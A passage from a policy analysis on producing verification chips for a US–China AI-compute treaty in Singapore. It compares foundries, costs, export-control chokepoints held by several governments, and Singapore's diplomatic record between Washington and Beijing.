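The table compares the candidate plants with two orders from the earlier calculations, both for 30 million chips on 300 mm wafers. The smaller order is 12,400 wafers, for the 25 mm² chip. The larger is 71,400 wafers, for the 100 mm² chip with a poor yield.

| | GlobalFoundries | UMC | VSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest process in Singapore | About 40 nm | 22 nm | 40 nm |
| Wafers a month at full build-out | About 125,000 | Over 83,000 | About 44,000, by 2029 |
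| Room in late 2026 | Probably little | Little on existing lines; space for new machines | None |
| Control | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi); US government stake rising to 7% | No controlling shareholder | VIS (Taiwan) 60%, NXP (Netherlands) 40% |
| Head office | Malta, New York | Hsinchu | Singapore, with the main parent in Hsinchu |
| Rewritable memory on the chip | Yes | Yes | Not announced |
| 12,400 wafers as a share of one year's full capacity | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
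| 71,400 wafers as a share of one year's full capacity | 4.8% | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Any of the plants could make the small chip. The process matters more if the treaty chip also has to repeat some of an AI processor's arithmetic. The circuits for that would take up roughly 80 mm² at 28 nanometres. They would need about 160 mm² at 40 nanometres, which is about one generation older, because each generation has usually halved the area. A wafer would then yield only about 200 good chips, and the order would grow to some 150,000 wafers. That is more than a quarter of VSMC's full annual capacity, so UMC would be the better choice for this larger chip.

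GlobalFoundries has the largest site and probably the best experience, but it would be the hardest for Beijing to accept. It supplies the Pentagon, and its shareholders include the US department that blocks exports to China. An agreement could station inspectors at the plant, and they might do a good job, but the choice would look bad from the start. Washington might dislike the choice of UMC because it has plants in China.

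UMC and VSMC have less of that problem. Taiwanese ownership is awkward for Beijing in principle, but Chinese companies have bought chips from Taiwanese foundries for decades. A foundry's nationality also does not determine which governments have legal power over its plant, and the machines inside the plant may matter more than who owns it.

The parties could also split the order between UMC and GlobalFoundries and put one chip from each in every device, similar to the paired chips that Aarne and Petrie describe. This would require a second design effort and a second set of masks, which would probably cost some millions of dollars. It would help against tampering and against trouble at one company, but not if Singapore itself stopped shipments, because both versions would be made there.

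### Buying ordinary capacity

The cheapest arrangement is to order wafers like any other customer, which would cost about $37 million for the smaller order. The foundry already has the machines and staff, and the first wafers would be finished about two or three months after the masks were ready.

The 8,250 wafers in the earlier example are only a few days' work for a large fab, but each wafer takes months to finish. It goes back to the same machines dozens of times as each layer is patterned, etched and filled, and it waits between steps. Treaty wafers would be scattered among other customers' wafers throughout the building, so inspectors who wanted to follow them would need access to most of the plant for months.

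Few of a foundry's other customers would welcome American and Chinese officials among their unfinished products, because the foundry holds designs from competing companies and promises to keep them secret. The short supply that Breen mentioned also weakens the parties' bargaining position. GlobalFoundries had about $11 billion in long-term customer commitments at the end of 2025, and a manager with a full order book can turn the parties down.

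The parties could buy the chips without supervising the plant and only compare samples with the published design. This may be enough for a chip that only logs power draw, particularly if inspectors have other ways to detect cheating. But if someone weakened the random number generator by altering its dopants, as in the experiment that Cankaya cites, the chip could produce guessable keys and still match its design. An unsupervised purchase therefore becomes less attractive as the treaty depends more on the chip's secrets.

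### Fencing off a line

A fenced-off line processes treaty wafers on separate machines in part of an existing plant. Inspectors can watch those machines without walking past anyone else's products. The foundry supplies power, purified water, trained staff and a working process.

The line needs at least one machine of each kind, which sets its minimum size, and a machine that prints patterns can expose well over a hundred wafers an hour. If every wafer needs 35 exposures and one machine does them all at a hundred an hour, it could still handle about 2,000 wafers a month, enough to finish the smaller order in about six months of production. This is a rough estimate, because a real line uses several types of printing machine and all of them stop for maintenance.

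UMC's first phase cost up to $5 billion for 30,000 wafers a month, or about $167,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. For VSMC's plant, the figure is about $177,000. At these rates, a line for 2,000 wafers a month would cost roughly $350 million, or less than $12 for each of 30 million chips. This would fit within the earlier allowance of $40 per device but leave less for inspection and packaging.

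The purified water supply could stay outside the fence, because contaminating it would spoil chips at random and would be unlikely to create a useful backdoor. The machines that print patterns and the stored masks clearly belong inside, as do the machines that implant dopants and the computers that send each machine its settings. If the fence enclosed only the printing machines, an attacker could still change a dopant dose from an office elsewhere in the building.

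Fencing off part of a working fab is disruptive because the machines are arranged to keep wafers moving. It is much easier where the floor is still empty, and UMC's new building appears to have such space. VSMC's second fab, if built, could include a separate room from the start, but the parties would have to raise this before the owners settle the design. GlobalFoundries' planned investment in Woodlands might offer a similar chance.

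After the first order, the line would be mostly idle. If companies keep installing 2.7 million AI processors a quarter, they will need 10.8 million small treaty chips a year. That is about 4,500 wafers, or 370 a month, which would use less than a fifth of the line's capacity. The parties could pay the foundry to keep the line ready, or build a large stockpile of chips and return the machines. Letting other customers use the line between treaty orders would save money, but inspectors would then have to check every machine again before the next batch.

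### Building a small dedicated plant

A dedicated plant would give the parties the most control. Singapore or a treaty body could own it, and there would be no other customers whose secrets needed protecting. It would also avoid having a foreign shareholder, which no arrangement with the existing foundries can do.

A small dedicated plant would cost more than a fenced line, because the parties would pay for their own building, water treatment, waste treatment and engineers. Large plants spread those costs over tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the small plant cost $1 billion, about three times the price of the fenced line, it would add $33 to each of the 30 million chips, which is most of the $40 allowance. But that allowance is 1 per cent of the price of a $4,000 processor, and for a $30,000 processor 1 per cent would be $300. Governments that badly wanted the treaty could afford the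 plant.

A plant built by a new treaty organisation might take too long. VSMC expects to take a little over two years to go from breaking ground in December 2024 to volume production in early 2027, with an experienced parent and processes licensed from TSMC. GlobalFoundries hopes to start building its first Japanese-funded fab in New York in late 2026 and bring it into operation in 2029. A new treaty organisation would first have to hire people and license a process, most likely from one of the companies it was trying not to depend on. It would also have no production record, and new plants produce many accidental faults that inspectors could mistake for sabotage.

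The New York project suggests a compromise. The US government and Japanese interests will own the factories, and GlobalFoundries will run them for fees over at least 20 years, Dina reports. Singapore could likewise own the treaty machines and the room that houses them, and hire UMC to operate them with its own process and staff. Ownership would give Singapore a legal claim to the equipment in a dispute. UMC's headquarters in Hsinchu could still order the staff to leave, so the contract would have to let Singapore keep the process documents and train replacements.

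A fenced line in UMC's new building looks like the best option for a first order, with the machines under Singaporean control if UMC agrees. The parties could first buy a few hundred wafers from the ordinary line to test the design. A room in VSMC's second fab is a reasonable alternative for a small chip that doesn't need rewritable memory. A separate plant makes sense mainly if the treaty is meant to last decades or if no foundry will accept inspectors.

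### Using a public research facility

Singapore also has public chip laboratories. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) runs the Institute of Microelectronics, from which Advanced Micro Foundry emerged. According to Yamada, A*STAR and the EDB recently launched a national brand, SG Semiconductor, to connect companies with the country's research facilities.

State ownership makes these laboratories attractive, but a research cleanroom is poorly suited to making 30 million identical chips. Its engineers often change processes to try new things, while a treaty chip needs a process that stays fixed. The laboratories would be better suited to making early prototypes, or to taking apart samples from the treaty fab in front of inspectors from both sides. Taking samples apart would require electron microscopes and skilled analysts rather than a production line, and it would let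 someone other than the foundry do some of the checking.

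## Checking which governments could stop a Singapore plant

Most of the machines, software and materials for a fenced line in UMC's new Singapore building would come from abroad, and foreign governments can cut off many of them. To find out which governments, an assessor can trace one treaty chip from its first design file to a data centre and ask who could interrupt each step.

### From design software to delivery

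Engineers lay out chips with specialised software, nearly all of it from three suppliers. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but based in Oregon. Customers rent the software, so it stops working when the licence key expires. In late May 2025 BIS told the suppliers by letter that sales to China needed a licence. They stopped selling there within days, and BIS withdrew the requirement in early July. A similar letter covering sales to a treaty design team would delay a new chip almost at once. It would do little harm once the masks were finished, because a foundry can print the same design for years without the software.

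Dependence on foreign machines lasts much longer. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead in machines for depositing films, etching them and inspecting the results. The finest layers at both 22 and 40 nanometres need immersion scanners, which print patterns through a film of water. Only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make these scanners, and ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. For comparison, American chipmakers buy 95 per cent of their equipment and materials from companies with head offices in the United States, Europe and Japan, though those regions physically produce only 68 per cent of the inputs, according to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026).

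The Dutch government has required licences since 2023 for exports of ASML's more advanced immersion scanners outside the European Union, and in 2024 it added two older models. A new production line in Singapore might therefore need Dutch permission before it could open. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Neither government has an obvious reason to stop a treaty fab, and both would more likely act at the US government's request than on their own.

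An installed machine can run without anyone's permission, but it needs spare parts and skilled repair. A plant cut off from both might keep running for some weeks with its own stock and staff, then lose machines one by one. A large fab could shift work to the machines still working, but the minimal fenced line would have only one of each kind, so it would stop when the first one failed.

Blank silicon wafers would be easier to secure than photoresist, because the German company Siltronic makes them in Singapore. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns, comes mostly from Japan and keeps for only months, so the parties could not store enough for a decade. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea.

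The finished wafers still have to go to a packaging plant, and the government of the country where it is located can block exports from it. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, Beijing barred exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. Carmakers began to run short within weeks, although many of the wafers came from Europe. The treaty parties can avoid this risk by packaging the chips in Singapore, which has plenty of packaging plants. After that, only customs officers in Singapore and at the destination could stop the chips from reaching the data centre.

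### How American law reaches a plant in Singapore

American export regulations cover American-origin goods wherever they go, so BIS can control a Lam Research spare part in a Singapore warehouse. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American components exceed a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS can control even goods that contain nothing American.

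The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that each of these rules sets two conditions. The first concerns the product, such as whether it was made with American technology or in a plant whose main equipment derives from that technology. The second concerns the destination, the user or the use. Nearly every chip made in Singapore meets the first condition because nearly every fab there has American machines, so the second condition decides whether a shipment needs an American licence.

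In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, and its Singapore subsidiary agreed to pay $300 million for selling 7.4 million drives to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, without a US licence. The drives came from plants outside the United States and were hardly a sensitive technology, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected to the customer.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to chipmaking machines by creating new direct product rules for them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that these rules brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction. The rules exempted machines from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not machines made in Singapore.

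An Entity List entry restricts what a company can buy. Suppliers need a licence to sell it any goods covered by the regulations, and BIS often refuses. The company may still sell its products for as long as it can make them. A committee of American government departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so adding a company is easier than removing one. The 140 additions of December 2024 included some with Singapore addresses, according to Holland & Knight, and BIS added two more in January 2025.

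UMC has direct experience of both the US Entity List and American prosecutors. In October 2018 BIS added to the list Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company that was developing its process with UMC. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers within days, UMC suspended the joint work, and Jinhua's new plant was close to a standstill by the following spring. UMC pleaded guilty in the same affair in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. An American judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing trade secrets, but not until 2024.

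BIS is unlikely to list UMC or VSMC over a treaty chip, because American companies depend on both groups. It could more quietly send a letter to their equipment suppliers, as it did to the software companies in 2025, and the letter could name a single production line. The Treasury could go further and block a foundry's dollar transactions, but that would be extraordinary for a company whose shares trade in New York.

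Rules on "US persons" restrict what people can do, wherever their tools come from. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Within a week, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. These limits do not cover ordinary work in Singapore, so an American engineer can repair a scanner in Pasir Ris today. But if BIS listed the foundry, the engineer's parts, software and manuals would need a licence, and little servicing is possible without them.

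GlobalFoundries is even more exposed because its head office is in New York State. American officials could deal directly with the people who manage the Woodlands plant and hold its process documents.

### The rule of November 2026

An American interim rule that names Singapore took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in a press statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) links the rule's timing to American suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that handled Nvidia chips.

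The rule concerns "advanced computing items", mainly powerful AI processors and the computers that contain them. BIS measures a processor by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Anyone who ships such items to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil now needs an American licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason and allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries. The requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). American cloud companies can therefore keep equipping their data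 centres in Singapore without a licence, while Singaporean competitors need one.

Under a separate provision, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with head offices in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count together. The provision also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying their processors, and those that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim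 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The part about foundries builds on an earlier rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which responded to designers who understated what their chips could do. It required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on an advanced process was a controlled AI processor. They could rebut the presumption if BIS had approved the designer or the designer met certain conditions. Otherwise, the foundry could package the chip itself and confirm a low transistor count, or a packaging company on an approved list could confirm it. The list has 24 companies, including GlobalFoundries and UMC.

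The November rule narrows these options. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains for the Korean chip industry that the presumption applies to processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. The transistor limit starts at 30 billion. A designer can no longer use either way of confirming the count if it or its ultimate parent is in Singapore, one of the other four countries, or China, Russia or another country of concern. Its only remaining option is BIS's own approval.

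The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. In it, BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Singapore replied that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round foreign laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The rule's details may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

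### Whether a treaty chip needs an American licence

A treaty chip's own performance is far too low to bring it under the November rule. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 for a chip that packs its performance into a small area. A chip that signs records has a TPP near zero. One that repeats the work of a single Blackwell computing block would score a few hundred at most, since the whole processor scores about 36,000 and has well over a hundred such blocks.

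The presumption about advanced processes does not apply at 22 or 40 nanometres either, if the transistors are flat, as UMC's are. It does cover any process whose transistors stand up from the surface as fins, whatever the node is called, including Intel's 22-nanometre process. If the parties later wanted a newer process in another country, a treaty design office in Singapore would need BIS's approval. They could avoid this by hiring a designer that BIS approved in 2025, such as NXP, Infineon or MediaTek.

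Encryption could also be an obstacle, since many countries control exports of chips that encrypt data. These controls generally exempt chips that only sign and authenticate, which is a good reason to leave any other cryptography out of the design.

Two older American rules can still restrict the chip's export, even though nothing covered so far appears to. Both depend on where the chip ends up.

The first is a direct product rule of October 2022 for supercomputers in China. It covers foreign-made parts for any system that can do 200 million billion single-precision operations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres. About 3,000 H100s reach that speed and fit easily into that space. Many of the data centres that treaty members would most want to monitor would therefore count as supercomputers, and a treaty chip installed in one would probably need an American licence, even if the chip was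 primitive.

The other applies to certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, and is the rule that was used against Seagate. Huawei makes some of the AI processors that treaty chips would have to monitor. If a treaty chip went into a Huawei server, the foundry would very likely need a licence. An assessor who checked only the chip's specifications would miss both rules.

A treaty chip shipped inside an AI server is subject to different rules, because the server is itself an advanced computing item. Sending the server to Singapore requires a licence unless the recipient qualifies as American. Sending it on to China also requires a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain processors. One of the conditions in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau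 at half the quantity of the same product sold for use in the United States.

The simplest approach is to ship treaty chips on separate cards and fit them at the data centre. Singapore would still want some AI servers to test the cards. A treaty body with its head office in Singapore could not use the exclusion for American companies, so it would need either a licence for even one server or an American contractor to run the tests. If the treaty chip has to share a package with an AI processor, an existing exception for manufacturing might help. The exception covers private companies and designs from approved or authorised designers, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps it.

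### China's levers

China controls exports of several materials that chipmakers use. It has required licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for tungsten products since February 2025. Ordinary silicon chips need little gallium or germanium. Tungsten matters more because it fills the vertical contacts between the transistors and the wiring. Companies in Japan and South Korea turn tungsten into the gas that fabs use, but much of the metal comes from China.

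A treaty fab would need very little tungsten. A film 300 nanometres thick across a whole 300 mm wafer weighs about 0.4 grams. Even at ten times that much per wafer, including waste, the 12,400 wafers of the smaller order would need only about 50 kilograms. The parties could buy that in advance, so a Chinese embargo might be only a nuisance to a treaty fab, though it could hurt the foundry's ordinary business much more.

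Beijing has also copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A month later it suspended the measure until 10 November 2026, and an assessor would have to check what followed. Rare earths go into the magnets and motors of chipmaking machines, so such a rule could delay spare parts even if the chip contained no rare earths.

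Other Chinese laws punish companies for complying with US restrictions. Under blocking rules issued in January 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign law it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Chinese court cannot make a Singapore plant ship chips, but it can award damages and enforce them against assets in China, such as UMC's two fabs there. VSMC has none, though its part-owner NXP has a packaging plant in Tianjin and many Chinese customers.

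The US could therefore order UMC not to ship, and China could penalize it for complying. The Chinese threat may make Washington hesitate or lead UMC to ask for a waiver sooner, but it would not get UMC a missing scanner part. If UMC had to choose, it would probably obey Washington, because it can survive losing two fabs more easily than losing its equipment suppliers.

### Taiwan's hold on its companies

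Taiwan's export law mainly controls what leaves Taiwan. Chips shipped directly from Singapore to a customer do not pass through Taiwanese customs, but masks, process documents and technical advice from Hsinchu may need permission. In June 2025 Taipei added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of controlled recipients, so Taiwanese engineers would have to be careful about helping with a chip intended for Huawei's servers.

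Taiwan's stricter rules apply to a list of protected core technologies, which includes chip processes at 14 nanometres and below but nothing that UMC or VSMC does in Singapore. The government also reviews large investments abroad, so it could delay money for a new phase of UMC's plant or for VSMC's second fab. It could not easily use that power against machines already installed.

Informal pressure may matter more. A Taiwanese government fund has a stake in VIS, and both parent companies depend on the government for land, power and permits in Taiwan. The head office could recall Taiwanese engineers from Singapore within days. Local staff could keep an established process running for some time, though they might struggle with a fault that only engineers in Hsinchu had seen before.

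Taipei has little reason of its own to stop a treaty fab. It might do so if Washington, its main arms supplier, asked, or if it disliked an agreement between the great powers that gave a Taiwanese company's plant to joint inspectors. Beijing could cut the plant's connection to Taiwan by blockading the island, without using any law, though a blockade would probably endanger the treaty itself more than its chip supply.

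### One batch for Beijing and Virginia

Suppose UMC makes a batch of 22-nanometre treaty chips in Pasir Ris, and a Singapore company tests and packages them. Half go to inspectors in Virginia, who will fit them in American data centres and report to China. The other half go to inspectors in Beijing, who will fit them in Chinese data centres and report to the United States.

The half of the chips going to Virginia needs no American export licence, since the United States is not a destination of concern under any of the direct product rules. China has no direct control over the shipment unless a rule like its suspended rare earth rule applies. American customs can still detain the chips or charge a tariff on them.

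For the other half, the inspectors' address in Beijing is not a problem if they only want to examine the chips in a laboratory. Installing the chips may require a licence, because American rules depend on what the exporter knows about the final use, and UMC would know this from the treaty. If the data centre counts as a supercomputer, or the servers are Huawei's, UMC needs a licence from BIS before the chips leave Singapore. If it shipped them without one, it would face the same kind of penalty as Seagate. If it waited for the licence, Chinese officials might accuse it of enforcing American law against China.

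If BIS refused to license the chips bound for China, the United States would lose most of its own view of what China is doing, because American inspectors would rely on those chips. A government that wanted to escape monitoring would be more likely to delay the chips meant for its own territory, which it could do through slow customs processing, without any export controls. A treaty has to deal with such delays wherever the chips come from.

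American control over machines and spare parts is more worrying because it can stop both halves at once. A government that no longer wanted the treaty might prefer this to withdrawing openly, and could present it as a routine licensing delay. Beijing has no option as strong. Under present rules, then, a Singapore plant fails the test that no single foreign government can shut it down. A plant in almost any other neutral country would also fail, since it would buy the same machines. Using Chinese machines would reduce American control but give Beijing some control of its own, along with more opportunities for tampering.

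A waiver would help, but a government can withdraw one. TSMC's plant in Nanjing had standing permission to receive American equipment until the US government decided in 2025 to end it, with about four months' notice. TSMC later received a licence that it must renew every year. Even with good waivers, then, a stock of parts and finished chips would be worth having. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small fenced line.

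| Off-switch | Who holds it | How fast it would bite | Waiver that would disarm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | Days for a new design; hardly at all once the masks exist | BIS licence for the treaty design team, with keys that do not expire |
| American machines, parts and engineers | United States | Days for engineers; weeks to months for parts | Standing BIS licence for the treaty line and its suppliers |
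| Entity List entry for the foundry | United States | Days for new deliveries; weeks to months for production | Licence that survives a listing and covers treaty work |
| Supercomputer and Entity List rules on Chinese users | United States | At once; both rules already apply | BIS licence for treaty chips at every declared Chinese site |
| AI servers for testing in Singapore | United States | At once; the rule is in force | BIS licence for the test site |
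| Immersion scanners and their parts | Netherlands or Japan, and the United States through American parts | Months for a new machine; weeks to months for repairs | Dutch or Japanese licence for the machine and its servicing, plus the BIS licence |
| Photoresist | Japan | Months, as stocks run out or spoil | Long-term Japanese export licence |
| Tungsten and other materials | China | Months; much longer with a stockpile | Chinese general licence for the treaty line |
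| Penalties on the foundry's Chinese business | China | Days for a threat; months for a court case | Chinese exemption for conduct under the treaty |
| Head-office staff and process support | Taiwan | Days for staff; months for unsolved faults | Taiwanese permit for technical support, with documents kept in Singapore |
| Export clearance | Singapore | At once | Advance clearance under the host agreement |
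| Customs at the destination | United States or China, each for its own half | At once | Duty-free entry and a deadline for release |

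## Judging Singapore's record between Washington and Beijing

Singapore's government is among those able to cut off supply from a chip plant there, because its customs officers can refuse to clear the chips for export. Whether the treaty parties could accept that power depends on how Singapore behaves when the United States and China want different things from it. Political scientists usually describe its policy as hedging, but they define the term differently.

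### Hedging, alliance and neutrality

Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a Malaysian political scientist, gave an influential definition of hedging in a 2008 article on Malaysia and Singapore. In his account, a state hedges when it faces high stakes and high uncertainty and offsets its risks by following several policies that counteract one another. It might trade heavily with a rising power, to profit if relations go well, while buying weapons from that power's rival in case they go badly. Each policy limits the damage if the other turns out to be a mistake, even though the two look inconsistent.

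Evelyn Goh, who has written widely on Southeast Asian strategy, puts more weight on avoidance. She describes a hedging state as one that looks for a middle position so that it never has to choose one power at the obvious expense of another.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper proposed a narrower test for hedging in 2015. They argued that almost every country in Asia trades with both powers, so trading with both does not distinguish hedgers from other states. They count a state as hedging only if it leaves real doubt about whose side it would take in a conflict. Singapore clearly hedges by Kuik's definition but is a borderline case by Lim and Cooper's, because American warships and patrol aircraft operate from its bases.

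Singapore has no alliance treaty with the United States like the one the Philippines signed in 1951, in which each side promises to help the other in a war. In 2003 Singapore turned down the status of "major non-NATO ally". A 2005 agreement instead calls it a "major security cooperation partner", which commits neither side to fight for the other.

Neutrality is a legal status. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral country may not let either side in a war move troops across its territory. It may let its companies sell arms, but any restrictions on those sales must apply to both sides. Permanently neutral states such as Switzerland and Austria promise in advance to stay neutral in any war, so in peacetime they also stay out of alliances and refuse foreign bases.

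Singapore has made no such promise, and could hardly make one while it hosts American naval ships. In 1971 it joined its neighbours in declaring Southeast Asia a zone of peace, freedom and neutrality, but the declaration was aspirational. That same year, Singapore entered a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia.

Singapore's leaders seldom call their policy hedging. Lawrence Wong told *The Economist* in 2024, shortly before becoming prime minister, that Singapore was neither pro-China nor pro-American but pro-Singapore. Ministers often say that they take positions on principle rather than for or against a country, and cite Singapore's 1983 UN vote to condemn the American invasion of Grenada.

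Singapore's fullest recent statement on AI is a September 2026 parliamentary reply from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026). The ministry said that Singapore decides whether to join an initiative based on its aims, the common interests involved, how it fits with existing commitments and the country's overall interests. It considered one-to-one comparisons between American and Chinese initiatives "less meaningful" than the whole relationship with each partner. This is a reasonable way to run a foreign policy, but a government could justify almost any decision with those criteria, so they would not help a treaty party much in predicting what Singapore would do.

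### What a treaty party would rely on instead

Without a pledge of neutrality, the parties would rely partly on a host agreement that binds Singapore under international law, and partly on Singapore's interest in keeping it. Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, describes Singapore as a small state of 6 million people and recalls that it convened the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago. A country of that size cannot make larger ones obey rules, so it gains more than they do when everyone follows them. Its economy also depends on foreign companies that trust its courts and contracts. Breaking a treaty that both great powers had signed, in order to please one of them, would weaken those rules and that trust.

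That interest is real but could change. If one power threatened something that mattered more to Singapore than its reputation, Singapore might decide differently. A state with a constitutional commitment to neutrality would at least find it harder to change course.

Still, permanent neutrality gives a treaty only limited protection. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. It was also home to Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to well over a hundred governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about this since 1993. Many of the customers presumably thought Swiss neutrality made the machines safer. When judging the risk of tampering, an assessor should therefore give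 far more weight to what inspectors are allowed to see in the plant than to the host's legal status.

Neutrality would help more against stoppage, because a neutral state must treat both sides' purchases alike. But the parties can write that duty, limited to treaty chips, into the host agreement, and Singapore would not have to close its bases to anyone.

Both powers have trusted Singapore as a meeting place. Beijing held its first high-level talks with Taiwan's representatives there in 1993, and Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president there in 2015. Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un there in 2018. These precedents are encouraging, especially the two involving Taiwan, the subject on which Beijing is most easily offended. But a treaty fab might need protection for decades, not just the day or two that a summit lasts.

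### Ties with the United States

Singapore and China established diplomatic relations in October 1990. The next month, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew signed a memorandum that let American forces use an air base and naval wharves in Singapore. The United States was about to lose its large bases in the Philippines, and in 1992 the US Navy moved a logistics command to Singapore.

The two governments have since widened the arrangement several times. Singapore built a naval base at Changi with a pier long enough for American aircraft carriers, and a 2005 agreement added cooperation on defence technology and counter-terrorism. American littoral combat ships have deployed to Singapore in rotation since 2013, and P-8 patrol aircraft since 2015. In September 2019 Trump and the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, extended the 1990 memorandum to 2035. A treaty signed in the next few years would probably run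 past 2035, and Washington could use the negotiations over renewing the memorandum to raise any complaint about the plant.

Singapore's air force also relies on American aircraft. It flies F-15s and F-16s, has ordered 20 F-35s, and in 2025 chose the P-8 as its next patrol aircraft. Many of its pilots train at bases in the United States because Singapore has so little airspace. The aircraft need American spare parts and software for as long as they fly, which gives Washington leverage over the air force similar to its leverage over Singapore's chip plants.

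The United States is the largest foreign investor in Singapore, and the two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2004. The United States still imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Singapore in April 2025. Wong told parliament that these were not actions one takes towards a friend, but Singapore did not retaliate.

### Ties with China

Since 2013, China has been Singapore's largest trading partner, and Singapore has been China's largest source of foreign investment, excluding Hong Kong. The two governments jointly sponsor an industrial park in Suzhou, an "eco-city" in Tianjin and a logistics and finance programme in Chongqing. Their free trade agreement dates from 2009, and they have upgraded it twice.

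In 2023 Singapore and China upgraded their relationship to an "all-round high-quality future-oriented partnership". The title carries no specific obligations, but Beijing ranks its partners by such titles.

Singapore also has military ties with China. The two armies first trained together in 2009 and the navies in 2015, and in 2019 the defence ministers signed an enhanced agreement that provided for regular and larger exercises. These exercises have remained modest compared with what Singapore does with the United States. No Chinese unit operates from Singapore, and Singapore buys no major weapons from China. Singapore recognises the government in Beijing, but its army has trained in Taiwan since 1975, which annoys China.

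Opinion among informed Singaporeans has moved towards China. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, cites an annual survey by the ISEAS research institute on which power Southeast Asia should align with if forced to choose. In 2026, 66.3 per cent of Singaporean respondents picked China, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier. She attributes the shift to trade and, in part, to anxiety about American tariffs. The survey covers mostly officials, academics and business people, not the general public, and a change of 19 points in one year suggests much of it could reverse. Still, a Singaporean government that stopped chips bound for China at Washington's request could not count on much support at home.

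### Four episodes of pressure

In 1994, Michael Fay, an 18-year-old American living in Singapore, pleaded guilty to vandalising cars. A court sentenced him to four months in prison, a fine and six strokes of the cane. President Clinton and some two dozen senators asked for clemency. Singapore's cabinet reduced the caning to four strokes out of regard for Clinton, and Fay received them in May. The American trade representative then said he would oppose Singapore's bid to host the first ministerial meeting of the World Trade Organization, but Singapore hosted it in 1996. Relations were cool for a few years, but American ships kept calling at Singapore, presumably because the US Navy's need for the port outweighed the dispute.

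In July 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. Singapore has no claims there, but at the time it was coordinating relations between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It called on all parties to respect legal and diplomatic processes, which Beijing took as support for the ruling. A Chinese deputy foreign minister said he hoped Singapore would not interfere. Jin Yinan, a general at China's National Defence University, said on Chinese radio that China should punish Singapore for damaging China's interests.

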